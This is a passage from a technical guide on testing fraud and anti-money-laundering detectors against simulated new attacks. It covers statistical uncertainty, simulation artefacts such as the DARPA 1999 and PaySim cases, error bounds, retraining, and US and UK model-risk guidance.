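The word "independent" in the example matters a lot. Suppose a team with less time builds only 20 mule rings, with 3,360 payments in total. The detector flags every payment in 12 rings and none in the other 8, so it flags 2,016 payments, or 60%.

If the team puts *n* = 3,360 into the formula, the interval is 58% to 62%. But once the detector has flagged one payment in a ring, the other 167 add no information, because it was certain to flag them too. With *n* = 20, the number of rings, the interval is 39% to 81%.

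Real results are rarely so all-or-nothing. Survey statisticians, who have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, estimate the effective number of observations as

*n*_eff = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

for *k* schemes of *m* payments each. Here ρ measures how far payments in the same scheme share the same result, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the detector always flags all or none. With 20 rings of 168 payments and ρ = 0.9, the effective number is about 22. Making each ring twice as long leaves it at 22, whereas building 40 rings raises it to 44. Even with ρ = 0.5, the 3,360 payments are worth only about 40 observations.

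A team that doesn't want to estimate ρ can resample whole rings instead. It draws 20 rings at random from its 20, allowing repeats, computes recall, and does this a few thousand times. The spread of those recall values shows the uncertainty in the estimate.

Schemes can also be related to one another. *SIR-Bench* has 794 test cases, but they are variations on 129 real incidents, produced with the help of a language model. For an agent that passed 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way if all the cases were independent, and about 8.5 points if variations on the same incident always passed or failed together. The true margin is presumably somewhere in between. Similarly, 200 mule rings that differ only in their account numbers are closer to one observation than to 200, so the team should also vary the amounts, delays, number of mules and start dates.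 Rings placed in the same quiet month may all be easy to find because they share the same background.

### Precision depends on how common the attack is

The number of schemes the team injects has little effect on recall for a simulated attack, as long as the schemes do not crowd one another out, but it strongly affects precision. Suppose the detector flags half of a new fraud's payments and, at its fixed threshold, also raises the usual 500 alerts a day about other things. If criminals make *x* of the new payments a day, the share of alerts that concern the new fraud is 0.5*x* / (0.5*x* + 500).

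| New fraudulent payments per day | Alerts about them | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 10 | 2% |
| 200 | 100 | 17% |

The detector is the same in every row. A team that injects 200 payments a day will get 17% from its software, and a team that injects 20 will get 2%. These figures differ only because the teams chose different values of *x*, so neither team has learned anything about precision.

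The test can measure recall and the number of false alerts a day, since the false alerts come from real background data. The team can then calculate how common the fraud would have to be to account for a given share of alerts. In this example, criminals would have to make at least 111 such payments a day for one alert in ten to concern the new fraud. An investigator who knows the business can probably judge whether that is likely.

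## Checking whether the simulated events resemble real ones

A detector that finds 65% of simulated mule rings will find about 65% of real ones only if the two are similar in the features the detector uses. A bank can check this for a familiar crime by comparing simulated cases with recorded ones, but it has no recorded cases of a new crime. If it had some, it would test the detector on those instead of on simulated cases.

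Most parts of a simulated attack do exist already, though, and the bank can check those one by one.

| Part of the simulation | What the bank can compare it with | In the mule ring |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Its own records | If the other customers are artificial, how many people a student normally pays in a month |
| Mechanics | The rules of accounts and payment systems | Nobody spends money that has not arrived |
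| Known components | Past cases and published figures | The size of scam payments, and how quickly known mules forward money |
| The combination, and the criminals' choices | Nothing yet | Ten students, two collectors and a weekly transfer abroad |

The choices in the last row make the attack new. The team can ask experts whether these choices are sensible and vary them to see how much recall depends on them, but it can't confirm them until somebody carries out the attack.

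*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) checks the first three rows more thoroughly than usual. Its simulator imitates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, including the central bank's scheme for returning stolen money. Each setting is taken from a published source, tuned to a single published figure, or listed as an assumption. For example, the mix of four kinds of scam is an assumption because nobody publishes the real one.

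Victims recovered about 9% of disputed money in 2025, and the simulator, with its settings frozen, came within 0.6 percentage points of that share. This is a much weaker test than matching a period that nobody used for tuning, because the researchers had tuned parts of the simulator to 2025 data. The simulator did not reproduce February to April 2026, when banks were adopting new recovery rules at different speeds, and Zeimarani and colleagues report that as a misfit.

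They also warn that mule accounts, which receive stolen money, are far easier to tell from ordinary accounts in PixSim than in reality, so they rule out using it to test mule detectors. A simulator that matches national totals can still be useless for testing a particular detector.

### The FCA's money-laundering data

In April 2026 the FCA published *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which describes a money-laundering dataset that the FCA built with the Alan Turing Institute, the consultancy Plenitude, and Napier AI, which sells detection software. The dataset was for a "data sprint", an event where firms try out new detectors without seeing real customers' data.

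The team started with real UK retail banking data that the supplier had already anonymised. Experts added artificial examples of well-known laundering methods, such as splitting payments to stay below a reporting threshold, moving money quickly through several accounts, and sending it in a circle. They varied each pattern. The team then used a generator called AIM (Adaptive and Iterative Mechanism) to produce an entirely artificial dataset from the combined data. AIM adds controlled randomness so that nobody can trace the output back to a customer.

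AIM generates each transaction independently, so it struggles to reproduce behaviour that depends on a sequence, which is a serious weakness for this purpose. If a mule receives €900 and forwards €855 two hours later, the generated data could show two unrelated payments. The team therefore chose accounts from the generated data and built the laundering patterns on those. As a result, the sequences participants see are presumably closer to what the experts imagined than to anything the generator learned.

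Gosland and colleagues found little difference between the overall statistics of the artificial data and those of the source, and call the artificial data a reliable substitute. This is good evidence about the background payments but almost no evidence about the laundering. In the earlier example, the bank handles 28 million payments in four weeks and the mule ring adds only 168, or 0.0006%, so the overall statistics would look just as good if the ring's payments were completely unrealistic.

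The team also ran standard industry methods on the data to see whether they could find the laundering, and reports a "spectrum of detectability", from easy to hard. It wanted this range because a dataset in which everything was obvious or everything was hidden would be little use at the event. But the range doesn't show that the data resembles real laundering, since real launderers have no reason to produce a convenient mix of easy and hard cases. The team also published no figures for the range.

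The team could not always tell whether a pattern in the finished data came from the laundering it had inserted, from the privacy protection, or from an unplanned interaction between the two. Gosland and colleagues warn that firms may take these ambiguous patterns for genuine signs of crime, which would distort their tests and give them false confidence. Other faults were easier to recognise, such as customers with implausibly many accounts and inconsistent branch identifiers. The team left in and documented any fault it couldn't fix without harming privacy or realism.

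The dataset's most important limit, which Gosland and colleagues state, is that it contains only known typologies, so it leaves out techniques that criminals already use but nobody has identified. A firm can use it to test for laundering that is new to the firm only if experts already know the technique.

### A detector that read one byte

The patterns that worried the FCA's team are artefacts, which the simulation leaves in the data but real events would not. The best-documented case of artefacts ruining a test comes from network security.

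In 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, to produce a test for intrusion detectors. Real traffic contains private messages, so the laboratory simulated the network of an Air Force base and attacked it. For *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (2003), Mahoney and Chan built a detector that "could not possibly work". It read a single byte of each packet that opened a connection and raised an alarm if the byte's value had not appeared in training.

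The version that read the third byte of the sender's address found 79 of 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the original competition had found between 40% and 55%.

Flagging new addresses worked so well because the simulated internet was tiny. Only 29 outside addresses contacted the base in the attack-free weeks, so an attacker almost always had a new one. On a real university server, Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 addresses, nearly half of which appeared only once, so a new address there doesn't indicate an attack.

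Another byte, the time-to-live value, limits how many routers a packet can pass through. Seven unrelated attacks had values of 126 or 253, which never occurred in the training traffic, probably because the laboratory generated attacks and ordinary traffic on different machines. A detector that read only this byte found 24 attacks with four false alarms.

Mahoney and Chan then mixed in real traffic from the university. The address detector found no attacks, and the time-to-live detector found five, with 43 false alarms. They also tested five serious detectors on the mixed traffic and judged whether each detection had a plausible cause. For example, a detector could plausibly recognize a flood of forged addresses from the addresses themselves, but a visitor being new is not a plausible sign of an attack on a public web server.

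| Detector | Attacks found in simulated traffic | Of these, plausible | Attacks found in mixed traffic | Of these, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

The researchers admit that their criteria are somewhat subjective, and the real traffic came from one server. Still, NETAD lost two thirds of its detections, including more than half of the plausible ones, so artefacts were not the only problem. Real traffic also contains many harmless oddities, such as misspelled commands and malformed packets, which cause false alarms that the clean simulation never produced.

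Many of the artefacts were in the background rather than the attacks. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (2021) found something similar in newer intrusion datasets. It compared traffic from two real networks with several artificial datasets, and the real networks resembled each other more than they resembled any of the artificial ones. A bank that injects simulated attacks into its own payment records avoids artefacts in the background, though the attacks may still contain them.

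A simulation can leave artefacts in the events it injects. *On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* (2019) sorts these faults into traffic that breaks the rules of a protocol and traffic that doesn't fit its surroundings, and lists overly clean data as a warning sign. Simulated payments could have the same faults. A customer might spend money she doesn't have, or a gang's transfers might all lack a payment reference on a network where most people write one. A simulated fraud ring is probably too clean if no payment ever fails or goes to a mistyped account.

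### Balances that add up only for thieves

The public dataset from PaySim, an early simulator of mobile payments, lists the sender's balance before and after each payment. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) found that the two balances and the amount agree, to within one unit of currency, for 99.45% of fraudulent payments but only 21.3% of legitimate ones. This difference is a well-known artefact of the dataset, as there is no reason for a bank to record balances more accurately when a payment is fraudulent.

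Sharma's gradient-boosting model had an average precision of 0.998 out of 1 with the sender's balances among its features and 0.768 without them. Sharma removed both balance fields, rather than only the feature that measured the discrepancy, because a model made of decision trees can reconstruct that feature from the balances and the amount.

According to *Explainable Fraud Detection with Deep Symbolic Classification* (2023), a model that predicts fraud whenever a payment equals the sender's whole balance is exceptionally accurate on data from the PaySim simulator. This shortcut is harder to judge because real thieves do empty accounts, so PaySim may be greatly exaggerating a real pattern.

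People still use PaySim's leaky columns, despite the warning in the dataset's documentation. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) keeps them in its experiments because too little information would remain without them. A high score on PaySim is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which columns the model used.

To avoid repeating the fault, Sharma updated all the balances consistently when injecting 40 artificial fraud rings into PaySim. A model without network features caught 30 of the 39 ring payments in the test set, and one with network features caught all 39. The perfect score may be partly an artefact. Most senders in PaySim make only one payment, but a ring's six transfers among five accounts have to reuse accounts, so the rings may have stood out simply because their accounts appeared more than once. Sharma also points out that payments from the same ring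 appeared in both the training and test sets.

### Looking for artefacts

Mahoney and Chan's foolish detector is the easiest check, and any team can copy it. The team builds the simplest possible rule from each feature of the detector being tested, then counts how many simulated attacks that rule catches within the alert budget. A rule can do well for a legitimate reason. In the hijacked-agent scenario, thousands of customers paying the same young shops should be a strong clue, because the scenario lists it among the observable traces. But if the hour of payment alone catches 90% of the attacks and the scenario gives no reason for it, the team has probably found an artefact of the simulation.

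A rule that uses one feature will miss artefacts that involve several, so the next step is to train a classifier to tell simulated events from real ones. Choosing the real events is difficult because the two sets must differ only in origin. A classifier could tell a simulated mule ring from ordinary shopping, for example, by the differences between crime and shopping, even if the simulation were realistic.

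One solution is to simulate innocent payments with the same software. The team could take real holiday organisers, rebuild their payments with the software that injected the ring, and train a classifier to tell the rebuilt payments from the originals. If the classifier can tell them apart, the software leaves a trace. The team can run the same test on a known crime by simulating account takeovers and comparing them with recorded ones.

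*Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection Under Data Scarcity* (Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of this kind on a camera system that looks for damage in hydroelectric turbines. The team had no photographs of damage, so they used an image-editing model to add cracks and wear to photographs of sound parts. They also made artificial images with no damage. Their detectors gave an undamaged artificial image a higher score than a real one 58% of the time. If the detectors had not responded to the editing at all, the figure would have been 50%, so they were reacting mostly to the damage and only slightly to the editing.

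When a feature looks suspicious, the team should measure how much the result depends on it by overwriting it in the simulated events with values from real, ordinary payments and scoring the events again. This is better than retraining without the feature, which would produce a different detector. Suppose recall on the mule rings falls from 65% to 25% when the team replaces the hours of the simulated payments with hours at which real students pay. Unless someone can give a reason why a real gang would keep the scripted hours, 25% is the safer figure. As in PaySim, the team must also overwrite any other fields that carry the same information.

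Investigators can also look for artefacts, provided they don't know which cases are simulated. The team might show them 20 pairs of files, each with one real and one simulated case of a known crime, and ask which is which. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The clues that gave the simulated cases away are usually more useful than the score. A new attack has no real files to pair with the simulated ones, so investigators can only look for details that are impossible or out of place.

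Expert review also has a weakness. In the Singapore exercise, the less varied attacks seemed just as believable as the more varied ones. Reviewers judge whether a story makes sense and don't read the hundreds of numbers that a detector responds to. Automatic measures of realism are not obviously better. *ASBench* (2025) found only weak correlations between how well detection worked and six standard measures of how closely artificial defects resemble real ones.

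A simulation that passes every check may still contain an artefact that nobody thought to look for.

### Two limits on the error

Even without knowing what the real attack will look like, it is possible to write down how wrong the simulated result could be.

Let *P* be the distribution of real attacks, *Q* the distribution of simulated ones, and *A* the set of attacks that the detector flags at its production threshold. Recall is *P*(*A*) on real attacks and *Q*(*A*) on simulated ones. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest gap that any set of attacks could produce:

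TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over all sets *S* of |*P*(*S*) − *Q*(*S*)|.

Since *A* is one of those sets, real and simulated recall can differ by at most TV(*P*, *Q*). If the distance is 0.1 and the detector finds 65% of simulated rings, it will find between 55% and 75% of real ones.

The accuracy of the classifier described above gives a lower bound on this distance (TV). Given equal numbers of real and simulated attacks, the best possible classifier labels a fraction (1 + TV)/2 of them correctly. If a classifier sorts 80% of fresh cases correctly, the distance is therefore at least about 0.6, and it could be greater because a better classifier might exist.

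Nobody can calculate the distance for a new attack, because *P* is unknown until the attack happens. Even afterwards, the bound is often useless. For example, if every simulated amount is a whole number of euros and no real one is, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any recall from 0% to 100%, even if the detector ignores the cents.

In *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried the calculation on images for which they had real anomalies. Their results range from 0.27 to 0.63 on the usual scale of 0 to 1 (they report 0.53 to 1.26 because they don't halve the sum of the differences). Even at the lowest value, a simulated recall of 65% could mean a real recall anywhere from 38% to 92%, and they conclude that the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

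The other limit concerns attacks that no scenario covers. Suppose a share *q* of real new attacks falls outside every simulated family, and the detector's recall on the rest is *R*. It might catch none of the attacks outside, or all of them, so its true recall lies between

(1 − *q*)*R* and (1 − *q*)*R* + *q*.

The three families tested earlier gave an overall recall of 51.5%, which already depends on guessed proportions. If *q* is 40%, true recall is between 0.6 × 51.5% = 30.9% and 30.9% + 40% = 70.9%. The width of this range is always *q*, so running more simulations of the same three families doesn't narrow it.

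This calculation assumes that simulated recall is exactly right within the families. If it could be wrong by 10 percentage points either way, the range widens to 25% to 77%.

The bank can't measure *q* in advance either, because that would mean counting attacks that nobody has imagined. Comparing two analysts' lists, as described earlier, gives a rough idea of how many scenarios are missing, but a single missing scenario could account for most of next year's attacks or none of them.

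### Do simulated results predict real ones?

Some researchers have tested whether the failures that the bounds allow happen in practice, by scoring detectors on simulated anomalies and then on real ones. They call agreement between the two sets of scores predictive validity. Nearly all the evidence on it comes from images, sounds and sensor readings.

*MIMII-Agent* (Purohit, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that listens for faults in five types of machine. A language model read a description of each machine and chose a sound effect, such as squeaking or rattling, to add to a recording of normal operation. Each score below is the chance that the detector ranks a faulty recording above a normal one.

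| Machine | Simulated faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Fan | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Gearbox | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Bearing | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Slide rail | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Valve | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The simulated scores fall in the same order as the real ones, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times, but the simulated values are badly wrong. An engineer who trusted the 0.78 for valves would have installed a detector that does little better than guessing. Sound effects picked at random nearly reversed the order, so even the ranking depended on choosing faults that suited the machine.

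For a bank, this suggests that if a detector scores 65% on mule rings and 30% on invented identities, the ranking of the two crimes is more reliable than the percentages as a guide to what it will catch. However, the evidence is limited to five machines and one basic design of detector.

Other studies test whether simulated anomalies can help pick the best of several detectors. Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection*, chose among 19 detectors for each of ten collections of measurements, such as heartbeats and server loads. They injected artificial anomalies, chose the detector that found them best, and scored it on the labelled anomalies. For four kinds of injected anomaly, including added noise and sudden cut-offs, this method was never significantly worse than choosing with labels for a fifth of the data. It beat a random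 choice on five to eight of the ten collections, but was significantly worse than the actual best detector on six to eight.

These results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers used labels to find out which kinds of injection worked, which a bank facing a new threat couldn't do. Some of the anomalies in the test data are themselves artificial. The researchers also scored every candidate at its best threshold, while a bank's threshold depends on its staff. *RAMSeS* (2026) criticises the method for assuming that injected anomalies resemble real ones.

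Simulated anomalies can be a poor guide to choosing a model when they don't resemble real ones, as Fung and colleagues found. They chose among ten image models using artificial anomalies made by blending normal images. When the task was to notice a bird of the wrong species, this method picked the best model for 109 of 200 species, while always choosing the largest model did so for 32. With photographs of industrial products, the method picked the best model for only 2 of 27 products, while always choosing the largest did so for 5. Real defects are small and look much like normal variation, whereas the artificial anomalies were further from normal. Fraud is probably closer to the industrial case, since criminals try to look like ordinary customers.

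Pröll and colleagues had more success with one of the same industrial collections by generating defects at four levels of severity. When they used the faintest defects to choose a model for each product, the chosen model scored on average 0.016 below the best one available for that product. The best single model for all products, which they had picked using real defects, scored 0.029 below the same benchmark. With more obvious simulated defects the gap was 0.024 or 0.025, so most of the benefit disappeared. A bank comparing two detectors should likewise simulate attacks that are barely detectable, because both detectors will catch the crude ones.

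A high score on simulated anomalies is, by itself, weak evidence that a model will detect real ones. In *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025), models usually scored perfectly on validation data that included artificial anomalies, yet some did badly on real anomalies of unknown types. *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (2026) is about using artificial defects for training rather than testing, but it also measured how much their direction differed from that of real defects in a model's internal representation. The more the directions differed, the worse a classifier trained on artificial defects did on real ones, with scores falling from 0.995 for surface textures to 0.70 for plastic transport boxes.

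Simulated changes in conditions, such as fog, seem to predict real performance rather better than simulated attacks do, perhaps because attackers try to avoid being recognised. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found correlations of about 0.69 to 0.86 between image models' scores under artificial and real disturbances.

No comparable study of payments seems to exist, but a bank could run a small one with a crime it already knows, such as account takeover. Someone who has never seen the bank's cases would simulate takeovers from a public description. The bank would then train a copy of its detector on data without takeovers, so that the crime is new to it, and compare the copy's recall on the simulated takeovers with its recall on the recorded ones.

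### Scoring an old simulation when the real attack arrives

When a real attack resembles one the bank has simulated, the bank can check how good its forecast was, but only if it kept the scenario, the simulated events, the detector version, the threshold and the predicted recall. It should also write down in advance what would count as a match, so that nobody is tempted to count a vague old scenario as a correct forecast.

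The bank should score the real cases with the archived detector, because it may have improved the current one in response to the simulation. It should also score the first weeks of the attack separately, because a scripted simulation forecasts only the period before the gang adapts.

The cases the bank knows about are a biased sample. Suppose it forecast 65% recall on mule rings and now knows of 30 real ones. The bank found 12 of them only because the detector flagged them. Victims or the police reported the other 18, and the detector had also flagged 6 of those.

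| Rings used | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All known rings | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Rings found without the detector's help | 6 of 18 | 33% |

The forecast looks excellent against the first row, but that row's figure of 60% is too high because a ring that the detector missed is counted only if someone else finds it. The second row is a fairer test, as long as victims and police are no more likely to find the rings that the detector misses than the ones it catches. It includes only 18 rings, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 12% to 55%, but the forecast still falls outside it.

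The bank can then look for the reason by training a classifier to tell real and simulated versions of the same crime apart and checking which features it uses. If real mules wait two days before forwarding money and simulated ones wait two hours, the team can change the delay, rerun the simulation, and see how much of the gap closes. The corrected delay may also improve other scenarios that involve mules. *FLASH* (2026), a study of industrial defects, uses a related comparison that a bank could borrow. It keeps the detector fixed, sets the threshold once with artificial anomalies and once with real ones, and compares the results on the same real test set.

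New attacks that match no scenario matter just as much, because they provide the only evidence about *q*. If eight new kinds of attack reach the bank in three years and three match nothing on file, the estimate of *q* is 3/8, or 38%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 76%. The bank should also weight each kind by how many attacks it produced, since a single unforeseen scheme could produce more attacks than the other seven kinds combined.

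## Acting on the results and reporting them

In the earlier example, a bank's detector found none of the 200 simulated hijacked-agent schemes. If that result still holds after the checks for artefacts, the bank has to decide how much to spend on defending against an attack that may never happen.

The team should start by tracing a few missed schemes through the system, because the cause of a miss rules out some remedies. If the bank doesn't score purchases below €30, retraining won't help the detector catch them. If the missed purchases score just below the threshold, reviewing more payments might be enough. If they look like honest purchases in every feature, the detector needs new information. And if the detector raised alerts that investigators dismissed, the problem lies with the review.

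### Choosing a response

A fixed rule is usually the quickest remedy. The bank could have an investigator check any shop less than 90 days old that sells to more than 100 customers' agents in one day. Each of the gang's 40 shops gets 125 purchases a day, so the rule would flag all of them on the first day of the thefts. It would also flag some honest new shops. A gang that learned of the rule could stay under the limit by spreading its purchases over 60 shops, with about 83 a day at each.

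The bank could instead cap what agents may spend at new shops, or hold payments to those shops for two weeks. The gang would find this harder to avoid, but every honest new shop would lose sales or wait for its money.

A new feature, such as the number of customers who began paying a shop in the past week, lets the detector weigh that signal against others. Building and validating the feature takes months. It may also have no effect by itself. If past frauds never involved a sudden rise in new customers, the detector won't have learned to treat one as a sign of fraud.

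If the bank lowers the threshold, it pays for more reviews every day, whether or not the attack comes. A response plan shortens the time between the first complaints and the bank's reaction, but it doesn't detect the attack. The plan might include a ready-made search for shops that complainants have in common, a contact at each company that makes shopping agents, and authority for someone on duty to block a shop. Accepting the risk costs nothing until the attack happens, but a named manager should sign the decision and set a date to reconsider it.

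Suppose a review costs €10 and the gang would steal €40,000 a day for 25 days if nobody stopped it. The other figures are also invented.

| Response | Cost per year | Loss if the attack comes | Expected yearly total at a 10% chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | €0 | €1,000,000 | €100,000 |
| Response plan that ends the attack after 10 days | €15,000 | €400,000 | €55,000 |
| Rule for young shops, with 15 honest shops reviewed a day | €55,000 | €80,000 | €63,000 |
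| Retraining on simulated events | €60,000 | €80,000 to €1,000,000 | €68,000 to €160,000 |
| Cap on agents' spending at young shops | €90,000 | €250,000 | €115,000 |
| New feature | €120,000 | €120,000 | €132,000 |
| Threshold that yields 1,000 alerts a day instead of 500 | €1,825,000 | €900,000 | €1,915,000 |

With these figures, accepting the risk is cheapest if the chance of attack is below 2.5% a year, the response plan is cheapest between 2.5% and 12.5%, and the rule is cheapest above that. The managers only have to agree on which range the chance falls in.

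The rule's figure is correct only if the gang doesn't adapt. If there is an even chance that it switches to 60 shops and steals the full million, the expected loss under the rule is €540,000 and the yearly total is €109,000, which is worse than doing nothing. The team should therefore test a proposed rule against a simulated adaptive attacker before the bank adopts it.

The table understates the value of the more general remedies because it counts only one attack. Doubling the number of reviews would also catch more of the familiar fraud, and the new feature might expose other schemes that work through shared shops. The team should rerun all its scenarios with each remedy it is seriously considering and add up the savings.

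### Retraining uses up the test

Once the detector has trained on the hijacked-agent scheme, that scenario no longer tests it against a new threat, but it can still show whether a later update has undone the repair.

A bank that wants to retrain therefore needs a reserve of scenarios that the people building the detector have never seen. If it has 12 scenarios in four families of three, it could hold back one whole family and one scenario from each of the others, and train on the remaining six. Testing on the single scenarios shows whether the training carries over to close relatives, and testing on the whole family shows whether it carries over to an unfamiliar family. Someone outside the detector team should build the reserve, preferably with different software so that its artefacts differ from those in the training scenarios.

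Reserved scenarios also become less reliable as a test when the team uses them to choose between models, even if nobody trains on them. Suppose the team tries ten versions of a detector, each with a true recall of 30%, on 40 reserved schemes and keeps the best. If chance affected each version's score independently, the winner would typically score about 41%. In practice the versions would tend to miss the same schemes, which would make the overestimate smaller but not remove it. Once a result on a reserved scenario has influenced a design decision, that scenario counts as used and the bank needs a replacement.

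There is little evidence that training on simulated attacks helps against real ones. The review of adversarial training by Lunghi and colleagues and the study of artificial industrial defects, described earlier, suggest that the benefits can be narrow. According to the review, accuracy elsewhere can also fall. Neither source shows how much a bank would gain from such training.

*Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025), by the FCA's Synthetic Data Expert Group, contains practical warnings but no experiments. The group warns that a model trained mostly on artificial data may learn artefacts of how the data was made. One simulated hijacked-agent scheme contains 125,000 purchases, while the bank labels about 31,000 real frauds a year, so adding the whole scheme would make 80% of the fraud examples artificial. The team should add a small sample of it or give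 each purchase a low weight. The group also considers it a warning sign if a model relies heavily on a few features after training on artificial data.

The group also recommends training on artificial data and testing on real data. This is impossible for an attack that hasn't happened, but a bank can rehearse with a crime it knows. It would build three copies of its detector and test them all on real account takeovers from a later period. The results might look like this:

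| Takeovers in the training data | Recall on real takeovers | Recall on other frauds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% |
| Simulated, from a public description | 32% | 57% |
| Real | 60% | 60% |

Here the simulated examples provide 12 of the 40 points that real ones would have, which is useful but far less than a score on simulated takeovers would suggest.

The last column may matter more. If the bank faces 100 other frauds a day, a drop of three points means about 1,100 more missed frauds a year, which would cost about €330,000 at €300 each. Stopping the hijacked agents would save an expected €92,000 at a 10% chance of attack, so in this case the fix would cost more than it saves.

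The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, recommended a related check in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). They advised banks to run the old and adjusted models side by side and compare both with actual outcomes. If the adjusted model does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one. For a repair aimed at a novel threat, this comparison can show any harm to everyday detection but not the benefit against the threat, because the attack has produced no outcomes. A strict reading of the guidance would therefore block almost every such repair. It seems more sensible to set a limit in advance on the harm to everyday detection and judge the benefit on the reserved scenarios.

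### When to test again

The 2011 guidance recommended reviewing every model at least once a year. That is a reasonable minimum for a simulated test, but a bank should also decide beforehand which events will start a new round. Some call only for rerunning old scenarios, which is cheap:

- a new version of the detector, or a new threshold or alert budget;
- a change to a data feed, a fixed rule or a supplier's risk score.

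Others call for new scenarios:

- a new product or type of customer, such as payments by AI agents;
- an attack on another bank, or a real attack that matched nothing on file;
- a sharp fall in what some kind of attack costs criminals.

US regulators' current list of reasons to re-examine a model covers changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data and market conditions. It omits changes in what criminals do, so a bank that copies the list will leave out the most important reason to re-examine a fraud detector.

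The FCA's expert group suggests writing down in advance which results would lead a team to revise its artificial data, such as a large gap between performance on artificial and real cases. A bank could decide that if recall on a real attack falls more than 20 points below the forecast, it will rebuild every scenario that used the same assumptions.

### What a sceptical reviewer should ask to see

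The reviewer might be an internal validator, an auditor, a supervisor or a customer of the detector's vendor. All of them should distrust a summary like "our system stops 65% of new fraud". They can check a claim like "the detector found 130 of 200 simulated mule rings at the production threshold, and none of 200 hijacked-agent schemes".

| Ask for | Be suspicious if |
|---|---|
| The scenarios' authors, their jobs and what they knew about the detector | The team that built the detector also wrote its test |
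| Every assumption, its source, and how recall changes when the assumption does | The sources are all "expert judgement" and nobody varied anything |
| Results for each scenario, with the number of schemes, the threshold, the money lost and the familiar frauds displaced | There is only an average, or a score that covers all thresholds |
| Realism checks on the attack itself | The only evidence is that the whole dataset resembles real data |
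| A list of every scenario the team ran, including those it abandoned | The detector passed everything |
| A record of which scenarios influenced training or tuning | Recall jumped after retraining and nobody used a reserve |
| Known gaps, such as attack families without a scenario and parts of the system outside the test | The team claims complete coverage |
| The decision on each miss, who made it and when it expires | Nobody has accepted the risk, but nobody has reduced it either |

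Most of this takes little effort if the team keeps records as it goes. The FCA's expert group recommends recording a dataset's purpose, its assumptions and who is responsible for it, in addition to the methods and weaknesses that belong on the data card described earlier. If experts wrote the rules that generate the data, the group also suggests documenting, justifying and reviewing the knowledge behind those rules. This applies directly to scripted attacks, where that knowledge is often the only evidence. The group also proposes "stage gates", which are points where a project must meet set standards before it moves from design to testing or from testing to production.

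A reviewer also needs enough power to get changes made. The 2011 guidance calls this "effective challenge" and says it depends on incentives, competence and influence. It suggests looking for cases in which a review led the bank to change a model or how it used one. A reviewer could ask what the bank did about the last three simulated threats that the model missed, because even good simulations matter little if the bank doesn't act on the results.

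### What US regulators changed in 2026

The 2011 guidance, known by its Federal Reserve letter number, SR 11-7, was the standard American text on managing models for 15 years. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It also replaces a 2021 statement about models that banks use against money laundering.

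| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing during development | A variety of market conditions, including scenarios "outside the range of ordinary expectations", and extreme inputs | May include held-out data, data from other periods, alternative assumptions and checks on data quality |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model, its purpose and its data |
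| After poor results | Consider modifying the model, relying on it less, limiting its use or developing a new approach | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model |
| Comparison with real outcomes | One of three core elements of validation | Still a main component |

The change in the top row matters most for novel threats. A bank could run every kind of test that SR 26-2 names without testing its detector on an attack it hadn't seen before. Comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes doesn't provide that test either. A validator who wanted money for a simulation could cite the old text's sentence about unexpected scenarios, but now has to argue from the general principle that testing should suit a model's purpose and importance. Still, SR 26-2 doesn't discourage simulation, since the agencies present their tests as examples.

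SR 26-2 isn't enforceable. The agencies say that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act if poor model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also covers only part of a typical fraud defence. A gradient-boosting detector counts as a model but a fixed rule doesn't, so a bank that responds to a missed scenario by adding a rule may be adding something outside the guidance. The agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", which leaves out a language model that talks to customers or investigates alerts. They still expect a bank's own governance to cover such tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic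 AI.

If an attack has already begun, a bank may need to deploy a repaired detector before it has finished validating it. In SR 26-2, the agencies accept that urgent needs can justify this, provided the bank pays closer attention to the model's limits, tells the people affected and adds suitable controls.

### British and European rules

The British counterpart is SS1/23, issued in 2023 by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the risk when a model falls short. A rule or spending cap that makes up for a detector's blind spot would fit naturally under the last principle.

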